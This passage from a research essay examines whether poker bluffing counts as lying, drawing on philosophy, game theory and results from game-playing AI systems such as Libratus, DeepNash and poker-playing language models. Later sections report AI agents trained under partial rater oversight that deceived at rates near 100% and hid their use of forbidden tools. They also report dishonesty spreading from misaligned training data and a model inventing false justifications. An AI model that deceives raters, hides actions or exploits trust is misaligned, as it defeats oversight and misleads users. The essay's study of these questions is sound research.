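The repeated completions are better evidence than the reasoning alone, because they show that adding a sentence changes what the model is likely to do next. Merrill and Srivastava also found that altering fewer than 10% of a model's attention heads, the parts that determine how it draws on earlier text, reduced commitment to deception, even in settings they had not used to choose the heads. Something inside the model therefore contributes to deception across several settings, although it need not be a representation of what the other player believes.

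Written reasoning can also leave out the real cause of a decision. Park and colleagues describe experiments in which a model saw several multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always (a). It then chose (a) for a new question and invented a complicated justification. A model's explanation of a bluff could be just as unreliable. The model might use information about its opponent's beliefs without ever mentioning them.

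The reasoning may also be an imitation of human writing. A model that writes about "representing a strong hand" could be repeating a phrase that poker players often use. Park and colleagues accept that the strategic behaviour they describe in language models could be imitation, but still think it is useful to model it as strategic reasoning. They responded in the earlier version to the related objection that language models only play roles. They argued that a system can learn to adopt deceptive roles, which can also cause harm.

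Sahbane and colleagues' definition suggests a test that doesn't depend on the written reasoning. Researchers could tell a model playing Bluff that its opponent will accept the next announcement whatever it is. If the model usually lies but now tells the truth, it was probably lying to influence the opponent's decision. Researchers could test a poker program in a similar way by changing the rules so that the opponent always gives up the pot, then recomputing the strategy. In the one-bet game, betting and checking a weak hand would then both win 1 chip, so bluffing would no longer have an advantage.

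## Whether the rules of the game change the answer

Everyone who understands poker knows that a bet is not a promise about the bettor's cards. People who defend bluffing for this reason may mean that a bluff is not a lie, that it is not deception, or that it is deception but wrongs nobody. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own argument.

### Why a bet is not a lie

Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people lie when they make a statement to another person, believe it to be false, and intend that person to believe it. A bluff does not meet this definition because a bet is not a statement. To make a statement, a person has to use signs with conventional meanings, such as words, Morse code or a nod in answer to a question. An unmarried woman who wears a wedding ring may deceive people, but she does not lie under this definition.

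Silence alone does not keep a bluff from being deception. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror named Eric Luis Meza kept quiet and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury, because everyone in the room understood what a raised hand would have meant.

By convention, a bet means nothing about the bettor's cards, so a bluff is not a lie under Sobel's definition either. But if two players had agreed that a raise to $250 meant a pair of aces, that raise would be a statement, and making it with a seven and a two could be a lie.

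Some writers don't require a lie to be a statement. One definition in the Encyclopedia counts any behaviour as lying if its function is to give others false information or deprive them of true information. A program's bluff could then be a lie even if the program intends nothing, because bluffing hides part of what its bets would otherwise reveal. But this definition, like Chisholm and Feehan's broad account of deception, would also cover every player who keeps their cards face down.

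### Games in which players make false claims

Other bluffing games do require statements. A reader's letter in WDTPRS's *ASK FATHER* (2019), a religious advice column, describes Cockroach Poker. A player puts a card face down in front of another player and says which animal it shows, truthfully or not. The other player guesses whether the claim is true, and the loser takes a penalty. The reader points out that a player who always told the truth would lose, and asks whether playing is a sin.

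The reader is right about the strategy. Even a player who told the truth 60% of the time would lose 60% of the exchanges to an opponent who accepted every claim. If the player tells the truth half the time, at random, the opponent can do no better than guess.

Players also make false claims in the card game Bluff, or Cheat. In liar's dice, they hide their dice and claim that at least a certain number of all the dice show a particular face. ReBeL plays both hold'em and Liar's Dice, so the same training method can produce bluffs that state nothing in one game and false claims in another. The defence that a bluff is not a statement therefore depends on the game rather than on how the program works. (One could also read a claim in liar's dice as a wager on the total, since a player who makes it loses if a challenge proves it false.)

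By the traditional definition, a person lies in these games when they make a false claim and hope that others will believe it. A column published by Face to Face Games argues that outright lies are wrong even inside a game, and blames them for the friendships that end over Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. It treats hiding information as harmless and bluffing as harder to judge.

### Carson's guarantee of truth

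In *Second Thoughts About Bluffing* (1993), Thomas Carson considers a house seller who would take $80,000 but says that $90,000 is the lowest acceptable price. This fits dictionary definitions of lying, but Carson argues that it usually is not a lie, because a speaker lies only if they guarantee the truth of what they say.

In ordinary conversation people implicitly guarantee that what they say is true, which is why "it's true that the sky is blue" means the same as "the sky is blue". But two hardened negotiators who routinely misstate their prices, and know this about each other, do not guarantee that those prices are true. On Carson's account, false statements about a player's plans in the board game Risk are not lies either. He admits that most people have no firm opinion about this case, and that he had none when he started playing.

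His definition does not require an intention to deceive. Suppose a defendant denies under oath that he was at a crime scene, although he knows a camera recorded him there. He may not expect anyone to believe him, but he is still lying, because a witness guarantees the truth of his testimony.

A listener's distrust might cancel the guarantee too easily. Carson objects that under a rival definition, a notoriously dishonest person could not lie to people who distrust him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says in reply that Carson's own definition seems to have the same result. Games avoid this problem because a practice shared by all the players, rather than one speaker's bad reputation, cancels the guarantee.

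### A false claim after the last bet

During the betting, a poker player can claim to have four aces without risking any chips, so a careful opponent gives the claim little weight. The Paul Ekman Group's *Spotting Poker Bluffs* suggests that the facial expressions and changes of voice that betray liars would probably expose a false claim when the stakes are high, but that most people don't know how to spot a silent bluff. Libratus and Pluribus can only check, bet, call, raise and fold, so they cannot make such claims.

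An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes a false claim that nearly led to a fight. A player nicknamed Mountain Mike had four twos, two in his hand and two among the first three shared cards. The last two shared cards were both aces, and his opponent, The-G, went all in. Mike knew he would lose if The-G held the other two aces, but he thought The-G would have raised earlier with that hand, so he called. Without showing his cards, The-G shouted that he had four aces. Mike threw his hand face down into the discards, which gave up the pot, and The-G then turned over a seven and a six.

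The-G's all-in bet was an ordinary bluff, and it failed when Mike called. The-G then won the pot by shouting. According to the article, this broke no formal rule, because a hand officially ends only when someone folds or the players turn their cards face up. The article argues that The-G still broke an unwritten agreement that deception stops when a player calls the final bet. As evidence, it mentions that bluffers usually admit defeat as soon as someone calls. It compares the agreement to boxing, where fighters agree to be punched during a round but not between rounds.

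The one-bet game shows why players would want such an agreement. Suppose that when the opponent calls a bluff, the bettor claims to have a winning hand, and a third of the time he believes her and throws his cards away. Calling a bluff then wins 2 chips two times in three and loses 1 chip one time in three, so it averages 1 chip instead of 2. Calling a value bet still loses 1 chip. She could now bet all her weak hands, making half of her bets bluffs, and he would only break even by calling. If her claims worked more than a third of the time, he should fold every time, and she would win the pot with every hand.

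The-G's trick worked only because Mike trusted him. Mike could have protected himself by turning his cards face up, because the dealer must then award the pot to the best hand on the table, whatever the players say about their cards.

The table applies the two definitions of lying to these cases. It assumes that the speaker wants the other person to believe the claim.

| Action | Traditional definition | Carson's definition |
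|---|---|---|
| Betting a weak hand | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| Naming the wrong animal in Cockroach Poker | Lie | Not a lie |
| Falsely claiming four aces during the betting | Lie | Probably not a lie |
| Falsely claiming four aces after the last call | Lie | Lie, if players guarantee the truth at that stage |
| Overstating the lowest acceptable price for a house | Lie | Usually not a lie |

### Does notice remove the deception?

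The psychologist Paul Ekman gives a different reason why bluffs are not lies. In *Why Don't We Catch Liars?*, Ekman (1996) treats lying as deliberately choosing to mislead someone who has no notice of it. This does not require a statement. Someone who leaves a job off an application that asks for all previous employment is lying, in his view, because the form creates an obligation to reveal it.

Ekman does not count deception as lying if the target has been notified of it. By this test, magicians and actors are not liars, but impostors are, and so is Uri Geller, because he claimed that his tricks were not magic. The rules of poker "notify the players that deception will occur", so a bluff is not a lie. A program's bluff would also fail Ekman's requirement that a lie be a conscious, considered choice.

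Ekman himself describes a bluff as deception. People can be deceived even when they expect it. The audience at a magic show knows it is watching tricks and can still be wrong about where the coin is. In the parlour game Liar, Liar, the players have all agreed to the rules, yet they still deceive each other, because they score points by making others believe false stories about their lives.

However, being told that bluffing is allowed can change what an opponent believes. Someone who has never heard of bluffing may take every bet as proof of a strong hand, but someone who expects bluffs can allow for them. If he does so correctly, Kartik and colleagues would find no false belief, though Sobel would still call the bluff deceptive.

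Rules affect whether a bluff deceives only through what the players know about them. If the rules allowed bluffing but nobody had told the opponent, his beliefs would be just as wrong as if the rules forbade it. The rules affect more directly whether he can complain, because a player who knowingly joins a game with bluffing has little reason to object to a bluff.

The permission also has limits. Ekman notes that a poker player may not use marked cards, although these too deceive opponents. The rules allow players to mislead each other about their hands by betting, but other kinds of deception need a separate justification.

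### Poker as a model for business and daily life

If a bluff is deception that wrongs nobody, the same excuse might work outside poker. Albert Carr argued in 1968 that it works in business. Lee's *Albert Carr on Business Ethics* quotes the main passages of his article, in which Carr wrote that deception and concealment are vital in poker and that nobody thinks worse of the game because of them. He concluded that nobody should think worse of business for having standards that differ from ordinary morality. He called the ethics of business "game ethics, different from the ethics of religion".

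Carson finds the comparison misleading because business people usually bluff in words and often make deliberately false statements. He still thinks it is usually acceptable for a negotiator to misstate a price limit if they have good reason to believe the other side is doing the same. Without such a reason, he thinks it is usually wrong, and he objects to taking advantage of an unusually honest or naive partner.

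The main objection to Carr is that expecting lies is different from consenting to them. Sherwood (2021) argues this in *A Lie Is a Lie*, comparing it to commuting through a dangerous neighbourhood, which is not consent to being mugged. He cites an experiment in which 96 business students represented a manufacturer that knew a part would be obsolete in three years. When the suppliers asked how long the contract was expected to last, 55% of the students lied, 43% concealed the truth and 2% told it. Results like these give negotiators a reason to expect lies, but do not show that negotiators consent to them. Many people also have to negotiate, because their job requires it or they need somewhere to live.

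Poker usually affects only the people at the table, which Sherwood calls a "closed circle". Business can also affect people outside the deal. In his example, a salesman lies about how much interest there is in a machine for packaging medicines. If the lie raises the machine's price, patients and taxpayers who took no part in the negotiation may end up paying more.

Sherwood also argues that negotiators cannot have silently agreed to lies, because saying so aloud would make their talk pointless. The customer would have no reason to listen if the salesman added that everything he said about other buyers might be untrue. This argument does not apply to poker, where an equilibrium bettor can announce how often she bluffs without losing anything, because her bluffs put chips at risk, whereas the salesman risks nothing by making his claim.

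László Mérő has used game theory and Kant's ethics to argue that bluffing is permissible in everyday life. Under Kant's test, an act is permissible only if the person could want everyone to act on the same principle. In poker, equilibrium bluffing does well on this test because bets remain effective even if all players bluff at the equilibrium rate and know that the others do.

Everyday life lacks some of the conditions that make this work. Poker players know that bluffing is part of the game, but someone arranging a holiday with a friend may not know that the friend is bluffing. Even if everyone knew, their strategies might not form an equilibrium. On this view, a bluff is deception wherever it happens. Poker permits it, and good play sometimes requires it, but that permission does not automatically cover bluffing people who have not joined a game.

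### Who has agreed to what

The four specialists who played Libratus are the easiest case. They knew that their opponent was a program, understood that good players bluff, and were free to decline the match. They did not know how often Libratus would bluff, but poker players do not normally know this about human opponents either. They had no grounds to complain about being bluffed, whether or not the bluffs deceived them.

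Bluffing may be acceptable even without consent. *Lying about Reservation Prices in Business Negotiation*, a reply to Sherwood, argues that if the setting is fair, some deception is acceptable because people assume the risk of it. Suppose a man announces that he does not consent to being bluffed, hears the other players laugh, and sits down anyway. He has knowingly and voluntarily taken the risk without consenting, and it would be unfair to make everyone else change their game for him.

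This reasoning does not cover a beginner who thinks that a bet is a promise about the bettor's cards, because he cannot accept a risk he does not know about. In the one-bet game, an equilibrium bettor gains nothing from the beginner's mistake, but a bettor who notices it and bluffs with every weak hand profits from it. Carson's objection to exploiting naive negotiators would apply to the second bettor. A program with a fixed strategy, such as Pluribus, would not adjust its play to exploit the beginner, although he would probably still lose to it in full hold'em.

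Understanding the rules is not always enough either. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine describes Tex, a rich man who announces that he will get drunk and play until he has won or lost everything on the table. The article argues that playing against him once he is drunk is wrong, because he can no longer make an informed decision to continue. Many poker players reply that Tex chose to drink. The article answers that this makes him responsible for harm he does to others, but does not excuse people who harm him. If this is right, the wrong has little to do with bluffing, since taking Tex's money with value bets would be just as wrong.

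A different problem arises when a poker site requires people to make their own decisions, and someone opens an account in their own name but secretly lets a program play. Even if the program bluffs exactly as often as an honest human expert would, the account holder is closer, in Ekman's terms, to an impostor than to an actor. The other players have accepted the risk that any bet is a bluff, but not the risk that their seemingly human opponent is a machine.

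The account holder is a person who wants the other players to believe that a human is playing, so doubts about whether a program can intend anything do not matter here. If the account holder promised the site that they would make their own decisions while planning to use the program, they also lied by the traditional definition. The deception does not depend on bluffing. In Kuhn poker, the first player has an equilibrium strategy that never bluffs, and an account holder who secretly had a program play it would mislead the opponent just as much about who was playing.

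The false belief can also be expensive, because a player who knew what they were facing could leave the table. With a big blind of $2, a program that matched Libratus's average win rate against the specialists would take $294 from a player over 1,000 hands.

A site could change this by announcing that some of its accounts belong to programs, without identifying them. Players would then know that any opponent might be a program, just as they already know that any bet might be a bluff, and could decide whether to keep playing.

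## What poker shows about deception arising from optimisation

The poker results support a general conclusion about learning. A learner whose only reward is winning will usually come to misrepresent its private information when four conditions hold:

- It knows something that its opponent does not.
- The opponent can see what it does.
- The two have opposed interests.
- The opponent's response depends on what he infers from what he sees.

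A learner can learn to bluff without anyone rewarding it for misleading others or showing it how, but only if the stakes make bluffing worthwhile. When the bet in Kuhn poker is at least twice the ante, neither player bluffs even though all four conditions hold, because a bluff gains nothing on average.

### Removing one condition at a time

If the opponent in the one-bet game could see the bettor's hand, he would call every bluff, so she would never bluff.

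Suppose her action is hidden, so that he must decide whether to stay in the hand before he learns whether she bet or checked. If he drops out, she takes the pot even if she checked. If he stays, he must match any bet. Having him write down "call" or "fold" in advance would change nothing, because his answer would still apply only if she bet. Under the new rule, if she has a weak hand and he drops out, she wins 1 chip whether she bets or checks. If he stays, she loses 1 chip by betting and nothing by checking. In equilibrium she never bluffs, because her bet cannot influence him and he would gain by always staying in if she bluffed at all.

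The players could also have the same interests. If they shared all their winnings, they would keep the pot whoever won it, so a bluff would neither gain nor lose them anything. A learner might still go on betting weak hands by accident. In CFR, for example, every regret would stay at zero and the program would keep choosing actions at random.

The result is clearer when the players share a goal that depends on the hand. Suppose one player bets or checks, the other guesses whether her hand is strong, and each wins a chip if he is right. If bets usually mean strong hands, betting a weak one makes him guess wrong, and neither wins the chip. She therefore does best to bet every strong hand and check every weak one.

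Sobel proves that in an equilibrium of a game with common interests, no message damages the receiver, meaning that no other message would have given him a better result. This is because the sender chooses the message that gives her the highest payoff, and the receiver's payoff is the same as hers.

The result rules out only harmful deception, and Sobel's definition also covers deception that does no harm. Suppose she holds a jack, a queen or a king, and he only has to say whether it is the king. With a jack, she could send a signal she uses only for jacks, or one she uses for both jacks and queens. The second signal is deceptive under the definition because it leaves him with a less accurate belief, but he gives the right answer either way.

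For the last condition, we can replace the opponent with a machine that calls a fixed percentage of bets at random. If it calls less than half the time, she should still bet every weak hand. But the machine draws no conclusions from her bets, so they no longer deceive anyone. Someone who saw only her bets could mistake them for an attempt to fool the machine.

### Bluffs in Stratego and other games

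The poker programs mostly learned through CFR, but programs trained in other ways have also learned to bluff. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes one of them, DeepNash, which learned the board game Stratego through self-play, without records of human games.

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. A player can see where the opponent's pieces are but not their ranks. When two pieces meet, both players learn the ranks, and the weaker piece leaves the board. The Spy is the weakest piece that can move, but it captures the 10, the highest rank, if it attacks first.

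DeepNash chooses moves with a neural network that takes in the board, the last 40 moves and the public facts about both sides' pieces, including which of DeepNash's own pieces have moved or been revealed, and outputs a probability for each move. It does not search ahead or calculate how likely each hidden piece is to have each rank. In training, DeepNash is rewarded for winning, with a penalty when it strays from a reference strategy and a credit when its opponent does. Nothing in this reward refers to the opponent's beliefs. Once learning has settled, the resulting strategy becomes the next reference, and in small games repeating this provably leads to an equilibrium.

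In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked matches against strong human players on the games site Gravon and reached third in the site's rankings. Perolat and colleagues describe three bluffs from these matches.

- **Positive bluff:** DeepNash chased an 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a piece of rank 2, as a player might do with the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy, attacked the Scout and lost the Spy.
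- **Negative bluff:** DeepNash moved its unrevealed 10 towards the opponent's pieces. The opponent attacked it with an 8, apparently taking it for a weaker piece, and lost the 8.
- **Scout as Spy:** DeepNash moved an unrevealed Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it looked like a Spy. A few moves later, DeepNash captured a 5 with its 7.

These examples are better evidence of false belief than a fold in poker, because players with accurate beliefs also fold to bluffs. Sending a Spy to attack an unknown piece makes little sense unless the piece is likely to be the 10, so the opponent in the first example probably thought it was.

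DeepNash's purpose is much harder to infer from the moves. Perolat and colleagues write that the program was "pretending" the Scout was the 10, but they explain that they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" to describe its play as a human observer might naturally interpret it. A network that had learned only that such moves tend to win would play the same way. Perolat and colleagues also chose these positions as illustrations, so the examples do not show how often DeepNash bluffs.

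DeepNash also plays as if hidden information has value. In one match, it had lost a 7 and an 8 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, with its opponent knowing almost nothing about its remaining pieces. In another, it could have captured a 6 with its 9 but assigned that move zero probability. Perolat and colleagues suggest that keeping the 9's rank secret was worth more than the capture.

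DeepNash learned without human games, but as with Pluribus, an expert helped find weaknesses during development. Vincent de Boer, a co-author and former three-time world champion, tested successive versions, and the researchers used his findings to improve the program.

Park and colleagues' survey of AI deception also includes feints by AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar sent forces to one area as a distraction and then attacked another. This is weaker evidence that optimisation alone produces deception because, as Perolat and colleagues note, AlphaStar's training included expert data. It could have learned to feint from human players.

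Game theory gives an independent reason to expect feints. Sobel discusses a model by Hendricks and McAfee in which an attacker divides resources between two fronts and knows which is more valuable. The defender gets only an unreliable signal of how the resources are divided. The attacker would like to concentrate on the valuable front while the defender guards the other, but a predictable attacker would reveal the plan. In equilibrium, the attacker uses a mixed strategy that sometimes misleads the defender. Bluffing can help even when the opponent sees a player's actions imperfectly.

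Bluffing also appears with more than two players. *Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes Solly, a program trained by self-play on a shortened version of Liar's Poker, a bidding game in which most players usually stay in for several rounds. Solly won more than half its hands and made money against elite human players, one-on-one and in larger games. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) quotes the researchers' observation that Solly "tended to use the rebid feature to bluff more than humans".

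### From games to other AI systems

DeepNash and the poker programs learned by different methods, but they all came to bluff because of the incentives in their games. None of them needed a deceptive aim. Developers therefore cannot rule out misleading behaviour just by leaving deception out of a system's reward. If the system has private information and gains when people draw the wrong conclusion from its actions, it may learn to mislead them.

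This argument faces several objections. Heads-up poker is zero-sum, while an assistant and its user usually share many goals. A poker program can practise millions of times with the exact rules and payoffs. The mathematics also limits how often the program should bluff, and the program cannot do anything outside the game. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* puts Solly in its lowest risk category, partly because nothing carries over from one game to the next. The same category includes the hidden-role agents of Aitchison and colleagues, which are trained with a bonus for misleading others. That bonus works only with a stable set of players, identifiable roles and opponents who reason about the probability of each role. Those requirements apply to one way of training deception, and an incentive to mislead can exist without them.

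#### Bluffing when interests only partly conflict

An example that Sobel takes from the economist Kristóf Madarász shows that bluffing does not require a zero-sum game. A sender learns whether something is good or bad, each equally likely, and reports it as one or the other. She earns B for a favourable report but pays a penalty P if the receiver audits the report and finds it false. The receiver wants to estimate the quality accurately. An audit tells him the truth, but its cost varies and only he knows it.

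In equilibrium, she always reports a good case truthfully and sometimes reports a bad one as good. By Sobel's definitions, the false reports are deceptive and damaging lies, and they are also bluffs. The game is not zero-sum because a truthful favourable report can earn her B without reducing his payoff.

With suitable numbers, the frequencies match the one-bet game exactly. Let B be 1 and P be 2, and let the cost of an audit be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 4/9. A false report then earns 1 − 2a on average, where a is the chance of an audit, so she is indifferent between lying and telling the truth when he audits half of her favourable reports. If she lies about half of the bad cases, one favourable report in three is false. Without an audit, his best estimate is a 2/3 chance that the case is good, with an average squared error of 2/9. He therefore audits when the cost is below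 2/9, which is half the time.

The threat of an audit limits her lying just as the threat of a call limits bluffing. Now suppose audits cost more, with the cost equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Even if she reported every bad case as good, his average squared error without an audit would be only 1/4, so he would audit at most a quarter of her reports. A lie would then earn her at least half a chip on average, so she would lie about every bad case.

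A bluffing rate of one in three does not measure how deceptive a player is, because the same player might mislead all the time in another game.

#### Evidence from language-model agents

Something similar can happen when people reward an AI agent without checking everything it did. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), researchers used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to succeed at tasks that included online shopping, role-playing and answering questions by searching. The agents' raters saw only part of the record. After training, the deception rate rose to nearly 100% in all the tasks. In the search task, some agents also hid their use of forbidden tools.

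This experiment gives more direct evidence about AI systems than poker does. The agents had information about their own actions that the raters lacked, so they could gain from actions that the raters would have penalised had they seen them. But the models already deceived in two of the three tasks before this training, so the experiment does not show deception arising from nothing. The researchers also designed a training method for raters with a limited view, which reduced the deception rate to nearly zero while improving genuine task success. Whether a system deceives can therefore depend as much on how people evaluate it as on how capable it is.

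#### Practice, containment and trust

The objection about practice has some merit. In the one-bet game, CFR learns within a few rounds to bluff an opponent who always folds. Outside a simulator, a system may receive too little feedback to discover a successful way to mislead people, or may receive feedback that penalises it. But a language model starts with far more knowledge than a poker program, so it may not need to discover deceptive tactics by trial and error.

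The limits of a game also make some kinds of deception impossible. Libratus could not make promises, hide a record of its play or talk an opponent out of calling, and its bets did not build trust that it planned to exploit later. Sobel mentions an earlier model of his in which a sender whose interests oppose the receiver's deceives him by telling the truth. Her honest statements persuade him that she shares his interests, and she later exploits his trust. A program that interacts with the same people over a long period could have an incentive to do this. Poker bluffs don't show whether it would, so evidence from poker can lead people to underestimate some risks of deception as well as overestimate others.

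### Language models that play poker

Libratus and Pluribus did not learn to bluff by copying human hands. It is much harder to rule out imitation in a language model. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) points out that the text used to train such models includes poker strategy books, forum discussions and analyses produced by solvers, which are programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies. A language model may raise with a weak hand because its training text describes good players doing so, even if its training never rewarded a bluff. The models in Poker Arena could have learned to bluff this way.

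#### Imitating a professional and a solver

In *SpinGPT*, Maugin and Cazenave (2025) deliberately trained a small language model to copy poker decisions. They first trained it on 320,000 decisions that Maugin had made as a professional in three-player tournaments, then on 270,000 hands from a solver mixed with 50,000 of Maugin's hands. The final model chose the solver's action in 78% of test decisions, allowing small differences in bet size.

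This training is also a poor way to teach a model how often to bluff. For each solver hand, Maugin and Cazenave marked the action with the highest expected value as correct. But in the equilibrium of the one-bet game, betting and checking a weak hand have the same expected value, so a model cannot learn from a single correct answer to bet half the time.

The version that had learned only from the human hands beat Slumbot, a strong older poker program, by 134 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per hand over 30,000 hands. The 95% margin of error was 129, so the result is only just distinguishable from a tie. The model had been going all in far too often because it had learned from tournaments with much smaller stacks, so before the match the researchers replaced its all-in bets with smaller ones. The final model did not play Slumbot, but it beat the earlier version by 132 mbb per hand, with a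 margin of error of 72.

#### Learning from self-play and calling a solver

*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models against programs trained for poker. Each pair played 100 games of Leduc hold'em and 100 of limit Texas hold'em. All eight models lost to CFR-based opponents in both games. Their losses in Leduc hold'em ranged from 8 chips for GPT-4o and o4-mini to 114 for the smallest model. Bad luck could easily explain an 8-chip loss over 100 games, but not the largest losses.

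Some models' reasoning did not match their play. One small model holding a three and a ten concluded that it should fold, then raised. In a record of the game, this mistake would look like a bluff. GPT-4o made the opposite kind of error when it judged a king and a ten to be weak, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning.

Dai and colleagues also trained a model to copy about 5,000 moves and written explanations from a CFR-based solver, then trained it through self-play with rewards only for the outcome. Its loss to the solver over 100 games fell from 36 chips to 14 in Kuhn poker but rose from 68.5 to 103.5 in Leduc hold'em. Because the model first copied the solver, even the improvement in Kuhn poker does not show that it discovered bluffing for itself. A version rewarded using the solver's regrets lost only 34 chips in Leduc hold'em, but this reward gave it much more information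 than winning or losing does.

The final system, ToolPoker, is a language model that queries a solver for its moves during play. It nearly matched its CFR-based opponents, losing 3 chips in Leduc hold'em and 5 in limit hold'em. But its bluffs come from the solver, and the language model mainly decides when to query it and explains the result.

#### Giving a model expert rules

Li and colleagues improved existing models without further training. Their system, PokerSkill, uses a fixed program to describe the situation, narrow the possible actions and give the model advice written by experienced players. The advice includes rules about which weak hands to bluff with after the last card. The table shows results against GTO Wizard, a near-equilibrium program, in mbb per hand, with standard errors in brackets.

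| Player | Ordinary instructions | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 (25) | −57 (21) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 (44) | −80 (29) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 (28) | −87 (64) |
| Rules without a language model | not applicable | −132 (19) |

The rules clearly helped the first two models. Claude Opus 4.7 improved a lot, but its standard error is too high to rule out luck. With the rules, GPT-5.5 did much better than a simple program that always took the first action they allowed, so the model contributed some judgement, though it was still working from expert instructions that explained when to bluff.

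Li and colleagues repeat an example in which Claude Opus 4.6 had three fours but described its hand as a worthless king and queen. If it had bet, anyone reading its reasoning would have thought it was deliberately bluffing, even though its hand was strong. Researchers therefore need to check both a language model's cards and its reasoning to tell whether it is bluffing.

### Whether misrepresentation carries over to other tasks

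Unlike a poker program, a language model trained on a bluffing game can apply what it learns to other tasks. This raises the question of whether the training would make it less honest in those tasks.

*SPIRAL* (2025) shows that other skills carry over from such training. The researchers trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game, with one version trained only on Kuhn poker. According to *Stratagem* (2026), the model received 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

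If only winning or losing counts and the game is one hand long, a player facing a bet should always call, because folding loses just as surely as calling with the worse card. A bluff would therefore gain nothing. Bluffing can help only if the number of chips lost matters, for instance because several hands decide the winner.

The researchers compared reasoning in 290 games with reasoning in 46,792 solutions to maths problems. Working through separate cases appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the maths solutions, but expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the maths solutions, so some habits carry over more completely than others. The eight tests of the trained models covered maths, science and general knowledge. None measured honesty, so a model could have improved on all eight while becoming more or less willing to mislead people.

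Evidence from outside games makes it plausible that dishonesty could spread from one setting to others. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers want, became dishonest in other situations, including lying under pressure. When such examples were mixed into ordinary training data, as little as 1% was enough to produce dishonest behaviour. Merrill and Srivastava found that the same attention heads influence deception in several settings, which suggests one way it could spread.

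A bluff differs from these examples because the rules of poker allow it. A model might learn that misleading an opponent is acceptable in poker without learning anything about how to answer a user. It might instead learn a broader habit of saying or doing whatever wins, which would be more worrying. The experiments with misaligned examples cannot show which of these a model would learn from poker.

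*Triadic Werewolf* (2026) adds a Jester, a role that rewards deceiving other players, to the hidden-role game Werewolf. Models write down lessons from their own games, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accumulated complex deception strategies this way. The researchers warn that the same process could in principle be misused to produce deceptive instructions for use outside the game, but they do not report that this happened. Because the lessons are in a text file, a person could read them, remove them or give them to another model.

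Any test of carry-over must also account for deception that predates the game training. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents competing through bids deceived even when their instructions did not mention deception. They deceived more often when the instructions allowed it, but they were not more successful. In multi-round bidding, high-performing models without a separate reasoning stage won 80% of the time when the instructions did not mention deception and 66% when they allowed it.

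Researchers could use two of the games in *SPIRAL* to separate the effect of bluffing from the effect of self-play. They could train one copy of a model on Kuhn poker, with rewards that make bluffing worthwhile, and another on noughts and crosses, which has no hidden information. Both copies would then do tasks in which they could hide a mistake from a user. If only the copy trained on poker hid mistakes more often than the original model, that would be evidence that the habit of bluffing had carried over.
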